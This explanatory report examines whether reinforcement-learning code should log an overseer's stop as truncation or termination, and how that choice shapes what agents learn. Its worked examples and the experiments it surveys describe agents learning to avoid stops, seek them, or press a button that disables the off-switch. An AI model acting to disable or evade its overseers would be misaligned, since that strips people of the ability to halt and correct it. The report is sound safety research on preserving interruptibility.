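# Recording oversight stops as truncation or termination in deep reinforcement learning

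## What gets recorded when an agent is stopped during training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate future scores and choose actions. Agents in training make mistakes, some of them serious, so a person or an automatic monitor often watches and can halt the run. The training code then has to record the ending either as termination, meaning that the task itself was over, or as truncation, meaning that only the recording broke off. The two records differ by a single true-or-false entry in a log, but the agent can learn quite different things from them.

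Here, a stop is any intervention by a human or automatic overseer that ends or overrides the agent's run for reasons outside the task. Many authors call it an interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. During training, a stop also becomes part of the data the agent learns from.

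### A robot and its learning target

A simplified version of the warehouse robot in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* works in two rooms. In room A it sorts boxes for a reward of 0.6 per step. In room B it carries boxes for a reward of 1 per step, but a supervisor stops it after half of its steps there. In the original, room B is the yard outside, where it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Nobody objects to the work in the yard, which has a higher reward because it is more important.

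The room is the robot's *state*, sorting or carrying is its *action*, and the 0.6 or the 1 is its *reward*. A real robot's state would include camera images, joint angles and so on. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Each step produces one *transition*, which consists of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. An *episode* is a run of transitions from a starting position to an ending.

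The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, also describes discounting as equivalent to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. So γ = 0.9 suits an agent that expects to continue for about ten steps. A stop that the code records as an ending adds to the chance that the interaction ends.

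The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. If nobody ever stopped the robot, always staying in room A would be worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and always staying in room B 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The robot starts out without these numbers and has to learn them. It does this with a *critic*, a learned function V that estimates the value of each state. One could train the critic by waiting for each episode to finish and adding up the rewards, but many deep methods learn from single transitions instead. The return from this step equals this step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the code can combine the reward it has just seen with the critic's own estimate for the next state to get a target for V(s), r + γV(s′). It then moves V(s) a little towards that target. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*. Some critics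 score actions in states instead of states alone. For those, the score of the best action in s′ commonly replaces V(s′), and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Bootstrapping has to end somewhere. The usual convention treats a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and pays zero for ever. Nothing can be earned after it, so its value is exactly zero, and the critic's opinion of it is irrelevant. A flag in the target takes care of this:

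target = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

The flag is 1 if the task ended on this transition and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose the supervisor stops the robot just after a step in room B, when the critic's value estimate for that room is 10. The robot's action and reward are the same however the stop is recorded. With terminated = 0, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which matches the critic's estimate. With terminated = 1, the target is 1.

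Many agents also store their transitions, including the flag, in a *replay buffer*, from which the code repeatedly draws samples for training. A flag chosen once can therefore affect many updates.

### Time limits pose the same problem

Training code commonly cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, which raises a similar question. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a cut can mean two different things.

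Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. Their smallest example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it gets a reward of -1 at every step. If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. The time limit is then a real ending, so the value of what follows is zero. The agent also needs the remaining time as part of its input, because jumping is right only at the last step and the first state otherwise looks the same throughout.

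In other cases, the time limit exists only to help training. Someone who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may still train it in short episodes so that it starts from many different positions. When time runs out, the robot is still walking and would have earned more reward. Pardo and colleagues call it a "common mistake" to treat this cutoff as the end of the task. They instead bootstrap from the last state, which considerably improved their agents' learning.

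Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping is right at time limits and at any other early ending whose cause lies outside the environment. They mention a training curriculum in which the code ends an episode as soon as the agent reaches a state it already knows well, and uses the critic's estimate in place of the remaining rewards. A stop by a supervisor seems to fit the description too, as long as the supervisor is not part of the environment. As the software shows, that condition is hard to apply. The critic's estimate at the point of the stop also has to be reliable, because the learning target depends on it.

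### Two signals, and no obvious place for a supervisor

Much research code gets this distinction from Gymnasium, an open-source library that standardises how environments and learning algorithms exchange data. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, returned a single signal, `done`, which was true whenever an episode ended for any reason. Programmers used `done` in the learning target where `terminated` belongs, which set the value of future rewards to zero at every time limit.

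The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, an account of the change by the library's maintainers, reports that most users treated termination and truncation as identical. The maintainers checked the top four tutorials that Google returned in July 2022 for DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and only one distinguished them correctly. Since version 0.26, the library has returned `terminated` and `truncated` as separate signals, which breaks old code. The maintainers did this deliberately. They rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without raising an error.

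Only `terminated` enters the learning target. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Handling Time Limits* gives the formula above as the correct code and the same line with `done` in place of `terminated` as incorrect.

Whether a supervisor's stop should be recorded as termination or truncation depends on which of the Gymnasium library's definitions one uses. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presents the library, defines termination as ending an episode for any state-dependent reason, and truncation as ending it for a time-based one. Under these definitions, a stop is a termination if the supervisor presses the button because the robot's arm is swinging towards a shelf, since that reason depends on the state.

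The Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for programmers, defines truncation differently, as a condition outside the scope of the Markov decision process, the formal description of the task's states, actions, rewards and rules of change. The condition is typically a time limit, but it can also be a robot physically leaving its bounds. The formal description normally doesn't include a person with a button, so by this definition the same stop is a truncation.

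The second definition is more useful because it bases the distinction on what the task is, but it doesn't say how to decide that. *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot falling down as a termination and a robot going out of bounds as a truncation. Both are physical events that depend on the state. They differ only because somebody decided that the task included staying upright but not staying in bounds.

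The choice between termination and truncation also affects behaviour, and a designer could reasonably want either result. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line is recorded as a termination, the agent may cross it on a path that would end in a crash a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its return. If it is recorded as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, so it drives the last stretch a little slower and more safely.

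### What happens after the stop

Supervisors stop agents in different ways, and the truncation and termination signals suit some of them better than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build graded interventions, from throttling and pausing to shutting the agent down, so a single system may well need several. Three kinds of stop matter for the training record.

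In a **stop and reset**, the episode breaks off and a new one begins. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) model an emergency stop this way in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. After the agent takes action a in state s, the overseer stops it with probability φ(s,a). In the two-room example, φ is 0.5 for work in room B and 0 for work in room A. Because the episode has ended, the code has to set either the termination or the truncation flag. Pronovost and colleagues remark that termination "would seem natural" but choose truncation, because terminal flags would alter the task's dynamics, which their method assumes are fixed.

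Their agent still receives a reward of −1 at each stop, because they want it to learn from the overseer's judgement. Truncation therefore removes the loss of future reward from the target, but it doesn't remove any penalty included in the reward itself.

**Stop and freeze.** The overseer holds the agent in place while the episode continues. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a collection of small test worlds, includes an example in which an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal at the far end of a corridor. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption, which holds the agent there, still losing 1 point per step, until the episode ends at step 100. An agent caught at step 10 loses another 90 points and never collects the 50. The agent can earn more by detouring to a button that disables the interruption.

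Neither flag is true when this stop occurs, because the episode has not ended. The log keeps recording steps in which the agent's actions have no effect. By step 100 the damage is already in the recorded rewards, and the choice of flag cannot undo it. To record the stop as a truncation, a designer would have to end the recording when the freeze begins.

In an **override**, the episode continues, but the agent doesn't choose the actions. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that a kill switch can give the operator manual control instead of freezing the agent. In *PAKT* (2026), a current robotics example, the operator holds down a button to pause the robot's policy and then steers the robot with an input device or by hand. The pipeline logs every one of these steps and adds them to both its demonstrations and its reinforcement-learning data, and training continues without a reset. Orseau and Armstrong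 model interruptions in general as overrides, where the overseer temporarily imposes a different policy on the agent. That policy may simply be to stand still.

An override doesn't end the episode, so the termination and truncation flags both stay false. The record needs to show who chose each action, because some learning algorithms would otherwise treat the operator's actions as if the agent's policy had chosen them.

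### The choice

Libraries don't automatically record a stop as truncation or termination. A programmer has to connect the stop button to one of these signals, and the choice depends on what the agent should learn from being stopped. If every stop is a response to bad behavior, there is a case for letting the agent learn to avoid stops. That would be a mistake for the warehouse robot, because it doesn't cause the rain that leads to its stops. It could learn unintended behavior, such as staying in room A or keeping people away from the button.

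Orseau and Armstrong call the desired property *safe interruptibility*. An agent has it if it learns to act as if nobody will ever stop it again, no matter how often people stop it during training. Such an agent should not learn to prevent stops or cause them.

They proved that certain simple learning algorithms have this property when stops take the form of overrides. Practical systems mostly use neural networks, and many of their stops end the episode. Recording such a stop as a truncation is about the easiest measure available, often requiring a single line of code. It remains an open question how well this keeps a deep reinforcement learning agent from learning to avoid its overseers, and in which cases it fails or is the wrong thing to do.

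## Why does a stop recorded as terminal change what the agent values?

In the warehouse example, one stop in room B lowered a learning target from 10 to 1. A stop follows only half of the robot's steps there, so the code trains the critic on the higher target for some transitions and the lower one for others, and the critic's estimate moves to the average. The code then uses each new estimate to compute the next targets, which changes the average again. What the robot eventually learns depends on where the estimates converge.

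### The two value equations

Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and E[V(s′)] the average value of the states that may follow. The stop probability is φ(s,a), as before. We assume for now that the decision to stop doesn't depend on which next state occurs.

With terminal recording, the target is r when a stop occurs and r + γV(s′) when none does. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

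Q(s,a) = r + γ(1 − φ(s,a))E[V(s′)]

With truncation, the target is r + γV(s′) either way, so

Q(s,a) = r + γE[V(s′)]

The stop probability φ no longer appears in the second equation, so the equation is the same whether the overseer stops the agent on every tenth step or every other step.

V(s′) depends on the values of the actions available in s′, so each equation has values on both sides. Values that satisfy an equation in every state form its fixed point, and further training leaves them unchanged on average. The derivation of the two equations is original, but it uses only the standard learning target, and closely similar versions of both equations have been published.

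Recording a stop as truncation is related to the update rule that Pardo and colleagues give for time limits, with a stop in place of the timeout. For terminal recording, the related work is *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, in which Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) model an agent that an outside observer can shut off, such as a self-driving car whose passenger ends the ride out of discomfort. The chance of a stop grows with the agent's accumulated misbehaviour, which the observer scores by a rule unknown to the agent. Their "Termination Bellman Equations" multiply all future value by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the current chance of a stop. They treat this factor as a discount that changes with the circumstances.

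The same interpretation applies to the robot. Recording stops as terminal lowers its discount in room B from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is appropriate for an agent that expects to continue for about two steps instead of ten.

Old data also stay valid when supervision changes, because φ does not appear in the truncation equation. A replay buffer may hold transitions from a period when the supervisor was stricter, or when the agent behaved worse and was stopped more often. If stops are recorded as terminal, those transitions carry the old stop rate into the new estimates. Pardo and colleagues made this argument about time limits and tested it on a grid maze that other researchers had used to show that large replay buffers harm learning. Once their agent bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the buffer hardly affected learning.

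### The unstated penalty

For the same critic, the truncation target exceeds the terminal one on average by

φ(s,a)γE[V(s′)]

Terminal recording therefore works as though the designer had subtracted this amount from the reward, although no such term appears in the reward function.

In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) train a one-tenth-scale racing car that often hits the walls of its track. After a collision, an automatic controller backs the car away, and it is driving again within a few seconds. Many earlier methods nonetheless record the collision as the end of the task. Honda and colleagues show that this removes the entire discounted value of the later driving from the critic's target, on top of the collision penalty already in the reward function. They call this loss a "hidden collision penalty". A faster recovery makes the loss larger, because the omitted driving would have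 started sooner. When they included that driving in the target, the car learned to go substantially faster than with conventional methods.

The penalty also grows with the critic's estimate of future reward. Early in training, these estimates are often near zero, so a stop carries almost no penalty. Once the agent is competent, the same stop carries a much larger one. If the critic's estimate for room B is 10, the penalty averages 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 per step, while the reward for the step is only 1. A designer who wanted to offset the penalty with a bonus would have to keep adjusting the bonus as the agent improved.

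An explicit penalty, such as the −1 per stop that Pronovost and colleagues use, has a fixed size. They warn that when stops are recorded as terminal, the loss of later rewards "dominates any other reward terms". In one test, their agent learned to avoid stops even though the reward included no penalty for them.

Some designers want this effect. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot to respect more than sixty limits on joint torque, contact forces and similar quantities. At each violation, the code multiplies the rewards from then on by 1 − δ, where δ rises with the size of the violation. For limits that the robot must never break, δ can reach 1. For the others, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation, the resulting policies exceeded the torque limits 0.5% of the time, against 8% for a rival method, and earned more reward. When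 any violation removed all future reward, the policies earned nothing.

Chane-Sane and colleagues choose what triggers the penalty and how large it can get, but when a supervisor stops a robot because of the rain, the designer controls neither.

### Two rooms and a button

The two-room example, with figures calculated for this report, shows how the penalty affects the robot's choices. The robot starts in room A. Moving to room B takes one step and earns no reward, and the supervisor stops the robot only while it is working in B. The discount factor is 0.9.

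Staying in A forever is worth 6, however the code records stops. If the code records stops as truncations, or if there are no stops, working in B forever is worth 10. The robot gets there one step later, so going to B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the best plan is to go to B.

With terminal recording, the value of working in B has to satisfy

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V

which gives V = 1/0.55 = 1.82. Going there is worth 0.9 × 1.82 = 1.64, so the robot stays in A. A robot that starts in B would even walk out, because the unpaid step back to A is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The more important work in B doesn't get done.

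Room A now has a button that permanently disables stops. Pressing it takes one step and gives no reward. Afterwards, going to B is worth 9 whether stops are recorded as truncation or termination, so pressing the button first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

| Plan, starting in room A | Value with truncation | Value with terminal recording |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 6 | 6 |
| Go to B and work there | **9** | 1.64 |
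| Press the button, then go to B | 8.1 | **8.1** |

When the supervisor's stops are recorded as terminal, the robot's best plan is to press the button that disables them, but when they are recorded as truncations, pressing it only wastes a step. The robot can learn this without a concept of a supervisor, as long as it tries the button a few times during training and its state includes whether the button is on or off.

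Even infrequent stops can have this effect. If the supervisor stops the robot after a fraction φ of its working steps, terminal recording makes going to B worth 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9φ). This is less than the 6 for staying in A if there is more than one stop in 18 working steps, and less than the 8.1 for the button if there is more than one in 81.

Both columns of the table are arithmetically correct. If each stop ends the episode, 1.82 is the discounted reward that the robot can expect to collect in B before the first stop. The 10 is what it would collect if nobody ever stopped it. The 10 is wrong as a forecast of what will happen under supervision, but it is the right value for safe interruptibility, which requires an agent to act as if nobody will stop it again.

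Forecasting stops without treating them as final would not solve the problem either. Honda and colleagues' method bootstraps from the state after recovery and discounts for the time that recovery took. This makes sense for a racing car, which loses time when it hits the wall. But if each stop held the warehouse robot for ten steps before it went back to work, working in B would be worth 2.54 under this method, and the button would again be the best choice. Honda and colleagues object to bootstrapping as if no time had passed, because in their setting it leads the critic to overestimate value after a collision and makes learning unstable. But the purpose of truncation is to leave out the lost time when the agent should not try to avoid stops.

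### When rewards are negative

So far we have assumed that the robot expects positive future reward, so recording a stop as terminal adds an implicit penalty. If the robot expects its total future reward to be negative, that penalty becomes a bonus.

Suppose that work in room B gives the robot a reward of −1 per step instead of +1, and that the robot can't leave. If it carries boxes carefully, the supervisor never stops it. If it carries them carelessly, the supervisor stops it after half of its steps. Working carefully forever is worth −10. With terminal recording, working carelessly is worth only −1/0.55 = −1.82, because no negative rewards are counted after a stop. The robot therefore learns to be careless in order to be stopped. It would do so for any careless-work reward above −5.5 per step. With truncation, both ways of working are worth −10 if their rewards per step are equal, so stops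 give the robot no reason to prefer either.

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, used simulated robots to test how the effect of termination depends on the sign of the reward. In one task, the agent had to balance a double pendulum, and a fall ended the episode. Kobayashi shifted the rewards by a constant to make them always positive or always negative, and trained twelve agents in each condition. With the value after termination set to zero, one algorithm scored about 8,660 on average when rewards were positive and 36 when they were negative. When rewards were negative, falling over quickly was the best way to stop losing reward. Results on a reaching task were less regular.

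Kobayashi also tried bootstrapping at every ending, including falls. The same algorithm then scored about 9,360 with positive rewards and 6,440 with negative ones. Even with positive rewards, a second algorithm scored only about 1,030 this way, compared with 5,500 when it used a terminal value of zero. A fall is a real failure, and the agent never experiences what comes after it, so the critic's estimate for a fallen pendulum can be badly wrong. These results suggest that treating every ending as a truncation is risky.

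The same bias also occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns its reward function from an expert's behaviour and the sign of that function is hard to predict. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks, tests for this bias in a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well on the first version and badly on the second, without learning anything about the task.

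Several results that appear to support termination as a teaching signal depend on rewards never being negative. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximising reward "are, in fact, aligned", but in their model every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a longer run can't lower the total. Chane-Sane and colleagues also assume that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies their method to a robot that climbs and jumps over obstacles, enforces this by adding 0.5 to the reward at each step and setting the result to zero if it is still negative.

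In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision, because every plan gains equally. When stops are recorded as terminal, adding a positive constant favors plans with fewer stops. The zero point of the reward scale, which designers often pick for convenience, therefore determines whether the agent avoids or seeks stops. Leike and colleagues note that if shutdown means a return of zero, an agent can gain by preventing or causing it unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. No single shift in the rewards can make that expectation zero everywhere, because it differs from state to state and changes as the agent learns.

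The usual fixes make endings unattractive. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends a penalty at termination or an "alive bonus" at every other step, and Kobayashi proposes setting the value after an ending deliberately low, whatever the sign of the rewards. These fixes suit a pendulum that should not fall, but applied to a supervisor's stops, they would teach the agent to avoid the supervisor. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an imitation learning method, instead learns a reward for the state after the end from the expert's demonstrations, so the ending counts as good or bad depending on whether the expert would have wanted to reach it. This removes the arbitrary value of zero after an ending but still doesn't make the agent indifferent to endings.

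### Returns over several steps

Many algorithms add up several recorded rewards before they fall back on the critic. Suppose the robot works three steps in room B, now at the original reward of 1 per step, and the supervisor then stops it. With truncation, the return from the first step is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 10

When the stop is recorded as terminal, the last term is missing and the return is 2.71. The error reaches all three steps at once instead of spreading backwards through repeated updates.

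Code has to stop the sum at both terminations and truncations, because the next entry in memory belongs to a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for calculating such returns quickly, stops the sum at either signal but adds a separately supplied continuation value only after a truncation. Leaving that value out also distorts the evaluation of trained policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) deals with robot trials that end in a manual time-out. An evaluation that assumes these trials would never have succeeded underestimates the policy. Bootstrapping reduces this error, which the paper calls "truncation bias".

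The completed return is less obviously correct when a person decides where to cut it. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state as the expected reward up to a time limit plus the discounted value of the last state, but their limit falls at a fixed step. A supervisor can stop the robot at any moment and for many reasons.

Yu, Mahmood and Sutton (2017), in *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove a result that covers stops at unpredictable times. Let τ be the number of steps before the cut. For a fixed policy in a world with finitely many states, the true value function satisfies

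v(s) = E[discounted rewards before the cut + γ^τ v(s_τ)]

where s_τ is the state at the cut. No other function satisfies this equation, as long as every state offers some chance of at least one real step before the cut. A stop that comes after an action always meets that requirement.

The result holds if the agent's state at the stop captures everything that matters for what would have followed, and the supervisor's decision to stop uses no information about the future that this state lacks. The decision can depend on anything that has happened so far, and on chance events, such as a coin toss, that don't affect what happens next.

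Random stops meet this condition. TD(λ), a standard learning method, in effect cuts each return with probability 1 − λ at every step and completes it with the critic's estimate. A supervisor who stopped the robot by coin toss would have the same effect on the returns. The condition also allows the supervisor to react to the past, for example by stopping the robot after it has dropped three boxes. But if those drops have damaged its gripper, the state has to include the damage.

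Truncation can distort the critic's estimates when the supervisor can see further ahead than the robot. Suppose half of the boxes in room B give a reward of 2 and half give nothing, and only the supervisor can tell which kind comes next. The average reward per step is still 1, so room B still has a value of 10. If the supervisor stops the robot before every worthless box, the log contains only rewards of 2, and truncation leads the critic to a value of 20. One-step targets have the same problem, because the worthless boxes never enter the data. Stops that protect the robot from dangers it can't detect distort its estimates in the same way.

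Recording the wrong next state can also bring back the original incentive. In Orseau and Armstrong's version, a person carries the stopped robot indoors. Suppose the code records a truncation but enters room A as the next state, because the robot ended up there. In the button example, going to B is then worth 7.6 instead of 9, so pressing the button, worth 8.1, is again the best plan. The next state has to be the one the robot was in when it was stopped, before anyone moved it.

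## What have experiments on stopped agents found?

The two-room example predicts that recording stops as terminal can teach an agent to avoid them even if its reward function doesn't penalise them. Pronovost and colleagues tested this with a deep reinforcement learning agent, recording every stop as terminal and attaching no reward or penalty to it. The agent learned to avoid stops and became much worse at its task.

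### The lunar lander

The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small spacecraft must land on a pad. Pronovost and colleagues first trained an expert on the task's true reward, then trained a second policy to imitate the expert. This imitator, the *prior policy*, was the starting point for further training under a simulated overseer. In their default set-up, the overseer stopped the run if the agent's action was worse than the expert's by more than a set amount.

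The further training combined soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, with residual Q-learning, which adapts a prior policy to an added reward without needing to know the policy's original reward. The added reward was usually −1 per stop, but in this test it was always 0, which gave the agent no incentive to depart from the prior policy.

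The agent nevertheless drifted away from the prior policy. Stops became rarer, and the success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues measure success with the overseer switched off, so the collapse reflects a change in how the agent flew, not stops that cut good landings short. They attribute the change to the loss of later reward, which outweighed the pull of the prior policy.

The result is striking, but it comes from a short appendix. Pronovost and colleagues typically repeat their experiments with five to ten random seeds (separate training runs that differ only in their random numbers), but they don't say how many they used here. They also don't show a matching run that differs only in counting stops as truncations.

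Such a run would help, because this training method can fail for other reasons. In a task with a simulated running robot, an early version of the method ruined the prior policy even though the added reward was zero. Pronovost and colleagues traced this to how they calculated the prior policy's action probabilities, and they corrected the calculation for all their reported experiments. The running robot then stayed close to its prior policy. They also chose the length of an initial phase, in which only the critic learns, by checking that performance stayed stable with zero added reward.

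These checks make recording stops as terminations the most likely cause of the lander's collapse. The main experiments support this explanation, since the same method landed successfully in about 99% of episodes when each stop was recorded as a truncation and carried a penalty of −1.

### What the agent had to lose

Since the added reward was zero, the future value that the agent lost at a stop must have come from somewhere else. Pronovost and colleagues don't identify it, but their equations leave two other terms. At each step, the method in effect rewards the agent with

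ω log π₀(a|s) + αH

Here π₀(a|s) is the probability that the prior policy would choose the agent's action, and H is the entropy of the agent's own policy, which measures how unpredictable its actions are. The weights ω and α set the strength of each term. The first term keeps the agent close to the prior policy, and the second encourages it to vary its actions. The rest of this explanation is an inference from the equations.

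In the theory, the two weights are equal. If the agent follows the prior policy exactly, the two terms cancel on average, because entropy is by definition the average of −log π. Every state then has a value of zero, so recording a stop as a termination removes no value. Under the theory alone, the test should have found no effect.

In practice, the weights can differ. The Lunar Lander settings fix ω at 0.001 but let soft actor-critic adjust α automatically. Suppose a prior policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If α is twice ω, an agent that follows this policy gains 0.325ω per step on average. At Lunar Lander's discount of 0.99, its discounted future rewards total about 32.5ω, and recording a stop as terminal removes them all. If α is half of ω, the average reward per step is negative, and the agent does better by getting itself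 stopped.

Since the lander avoided stops, the sum of the two terms was probably positive, though errors in the critic could have had a similar effect. The sign is hard to work out in advance because Lunar Lander's actions are continuous, and the entropy of continuous actions can be negative. If this explanation is right, the value that drove the agent away from stops came from terms that the method includes to regulate training, not from anything to do with landing, and a designer who checked the reward function for an incentive to avoid stops would not have found one.

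### The cart that moved left

Richard Möhn looked for the same effect in 2017 with much simpler learning algorithms. He used cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it and earns 1 point per step. In the interrupted version, he stopped the agent whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units right of centre. An agent that learned to avoid stops should keep the cart further to the left.

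He compared Q-learning with Sarsa. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates an action's value as if the best available actions will follow. Sarsa is on-policy because it bases its estimate on what the agent actually does next, including its mistakes. Both estimated values with a weighted sum of fixed features, so this was not deep reinforcement learning.

*Outdated*, the first version of Möhn's study, reported that Sarsa spent 4 to 6 times as many steps on the left with stops as without them, and Q-learning 2 to 3 times as many. Möhn withdrew this conclusion after Stuart Armstrong pointed out a counting error. Writing as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, he explained that he had ignored steps beyond 1.0 but resumed counting when the cart came back. Only an agent that was not stopped could come back. Its extra steps near the right-hand limit made the stopped agent seem to prefer the left,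 even if both behaved identically until they crossed that limit.

Once he stopped counting at the first crossing, the pattern became unclear. The withdrawn notebook lists five comparisons for each algorithm. The stopped agent spent a larger share of its time on the right than the agent without stops in two of the Sarsa comparisons and one of the Q-learning comparisons.

Möhn, in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, then analysed ten times as much data. He trained each algorithm from scratch at least 156 times with stops and at least 156 times without, for 200 episodes of up to 500 steps each time. He also fixed a flaw that had made the agents always choose the same direction when both looked equally good. The cart's position, with 0 as the centre and negative numbers to the left, came out as follows:

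| Algorithm | Mean without stops | Mean with stops | Standard deviation without stops | Standard deviation with stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 | 0.450 | 0.374 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | 0.485 | 0.394 |

Both algorithms kept the cart further left when stops occurred, as predicted, but the shifts were less than a fifth of the standard deviation. The cart's position also varied less. An agent that merely stayed away from the right-hand limit would produce both changes.

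Möhn drew almost no conclusions and ended with a list of questions, including whether the results had settled enough to interpret. The distribution of positions for Q-learning had looked stable for six million steps and then started to change again. The figures are weak evidence that the agents avoided stops, and he didn't run the comparison most relevant here, between two ways of recording the same stop.

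It is not entirely clear whether his code recorded stops as truncation or termination. A stop gave a reward of 0 and ended the episode, which suggests termination. But a demonstration run in the withdrawn notebook sets an option called `is_continuing_env` to true, as does *Q-learning for the OffSwitchCartPole-v0*, a 2016 training script by rmoehn. The option's name suggests that the code may have treated the task as continuing after an episode ended, which would be closer to truncation. Neither the notebook nor the script shows what the option does.

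Another detail suggests that the option made little difference. The environment marked a stop with an extra signal in the agent's observation. In Möhn's notebook, the agents in the interrupted version had twice as many weights as the others, apparently one set for each value of that signal. All weights started at zero. Because the episode ended at the stop, the agent never acted in a stopped state, so the weights for such states would have stayed at zero. If so, even code that bootstrapped from the stopped state would have added a value of zero, just as terminal recording does.

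This is an inference from the code, but anyone who implements truncation could make the same mistake. Bootstrapping preserves the value of future rewards only if the critic evaluates the state as it would have been without the stop. If the observation includes a "stopped" signal that appears only at the end of episodes, the critic never learns the value of states with that signal.

### A freeze instead of an ending

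Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each in the off-switch gridworld, the corridor world described earlier. The agents could disable stops by pressing a button that switches off the freezing tile. One agent, A2C, is on-policy and learns from the results of its current behaviour. The other, Rainbow, is off-policy and extends DQN, the method mentioned earlier.

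A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow learned to ignore the freezes. Leike and colleagues ran each agent with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C sometimes failed to train properly. The results describe only runs in which training went reasonably well.

Rainbow gave up a lot of reward by ignoring the button. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps, the tile is on the fifth, and the detour to the button adds four steps. If an agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, it scores 40 on the direct route if it gets through and −100 if it freezes. If both outcomes are equally likely, it averages −30. An agent that presses the button always scores 36.

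Rainbow ignored this difference because of how it recorded its actions. A frozen agent may keep choosing to go left, towards the goal, but the environment replaces its action with "up", which leaves it on the same tile. Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the environment carried out. The agent therefore learned that going up from the tile leads nowhere. Its estimate for going left came only from episodes in which it could move freely. Since Rainbow values a state by its best action, the tile kept its full value.

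Without this change, the log would have recorded the freeze as a result of the agent's choice. In the illustration, an agent that kept trying to go left would record up to 95 failed moves in each frozen episode, against one successful move in each free episode. Going left would look like a bad action, and pressing the button would look better. Off-policy learning therefore wasn't enough to make Rainbow indifferent to the freezes, because the log also had to show which action was carried out.

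Truncation at step 100 would not have helped A2C, because it had already lost points during the frozen steps. The gridworld results are therefore evidence about overrides and off-policy learning. They don't show whether truncation would keep an agent like A2C away from the button if the stop ended the episode.

### Evidence from time limits

There is more evidence on bootstrapping when an episode ends at a time limit. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. The agent lost 1 point with each move, and every episode ended after at most three steps. A Q-learning agent that treated the time limit as terminal always headed for the nearer goal, whatever it was worth, while one that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the more valuable goal.

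Their equations show that this happens because, on average, the agent runs out of time after one in three of the moves it makes from squares that aren't next to a goal. With terminal recording, this has the same effect as a supervisor who stops the agent with probability 1/3 after each of those moves. The larger goal is worth 49 from the square next to it, and about 31, 20 and 12 from two, three and four moves away. An agent four moves from the larger goal and one move from the smaller therefore chooses the smaller, which is worth 19 from there. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the larger goal is still worth about 45 from four moves away.

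They also tested the method on simulated robots, using PPO, a widely used on-policy deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with ten seeds per task. They trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps, then measured how long each could keep going, up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at the time limit performed significantly better than those that treated it as terminal. One hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

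In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while the test lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent again did much better, although it had rarely seen what happens after the first target.

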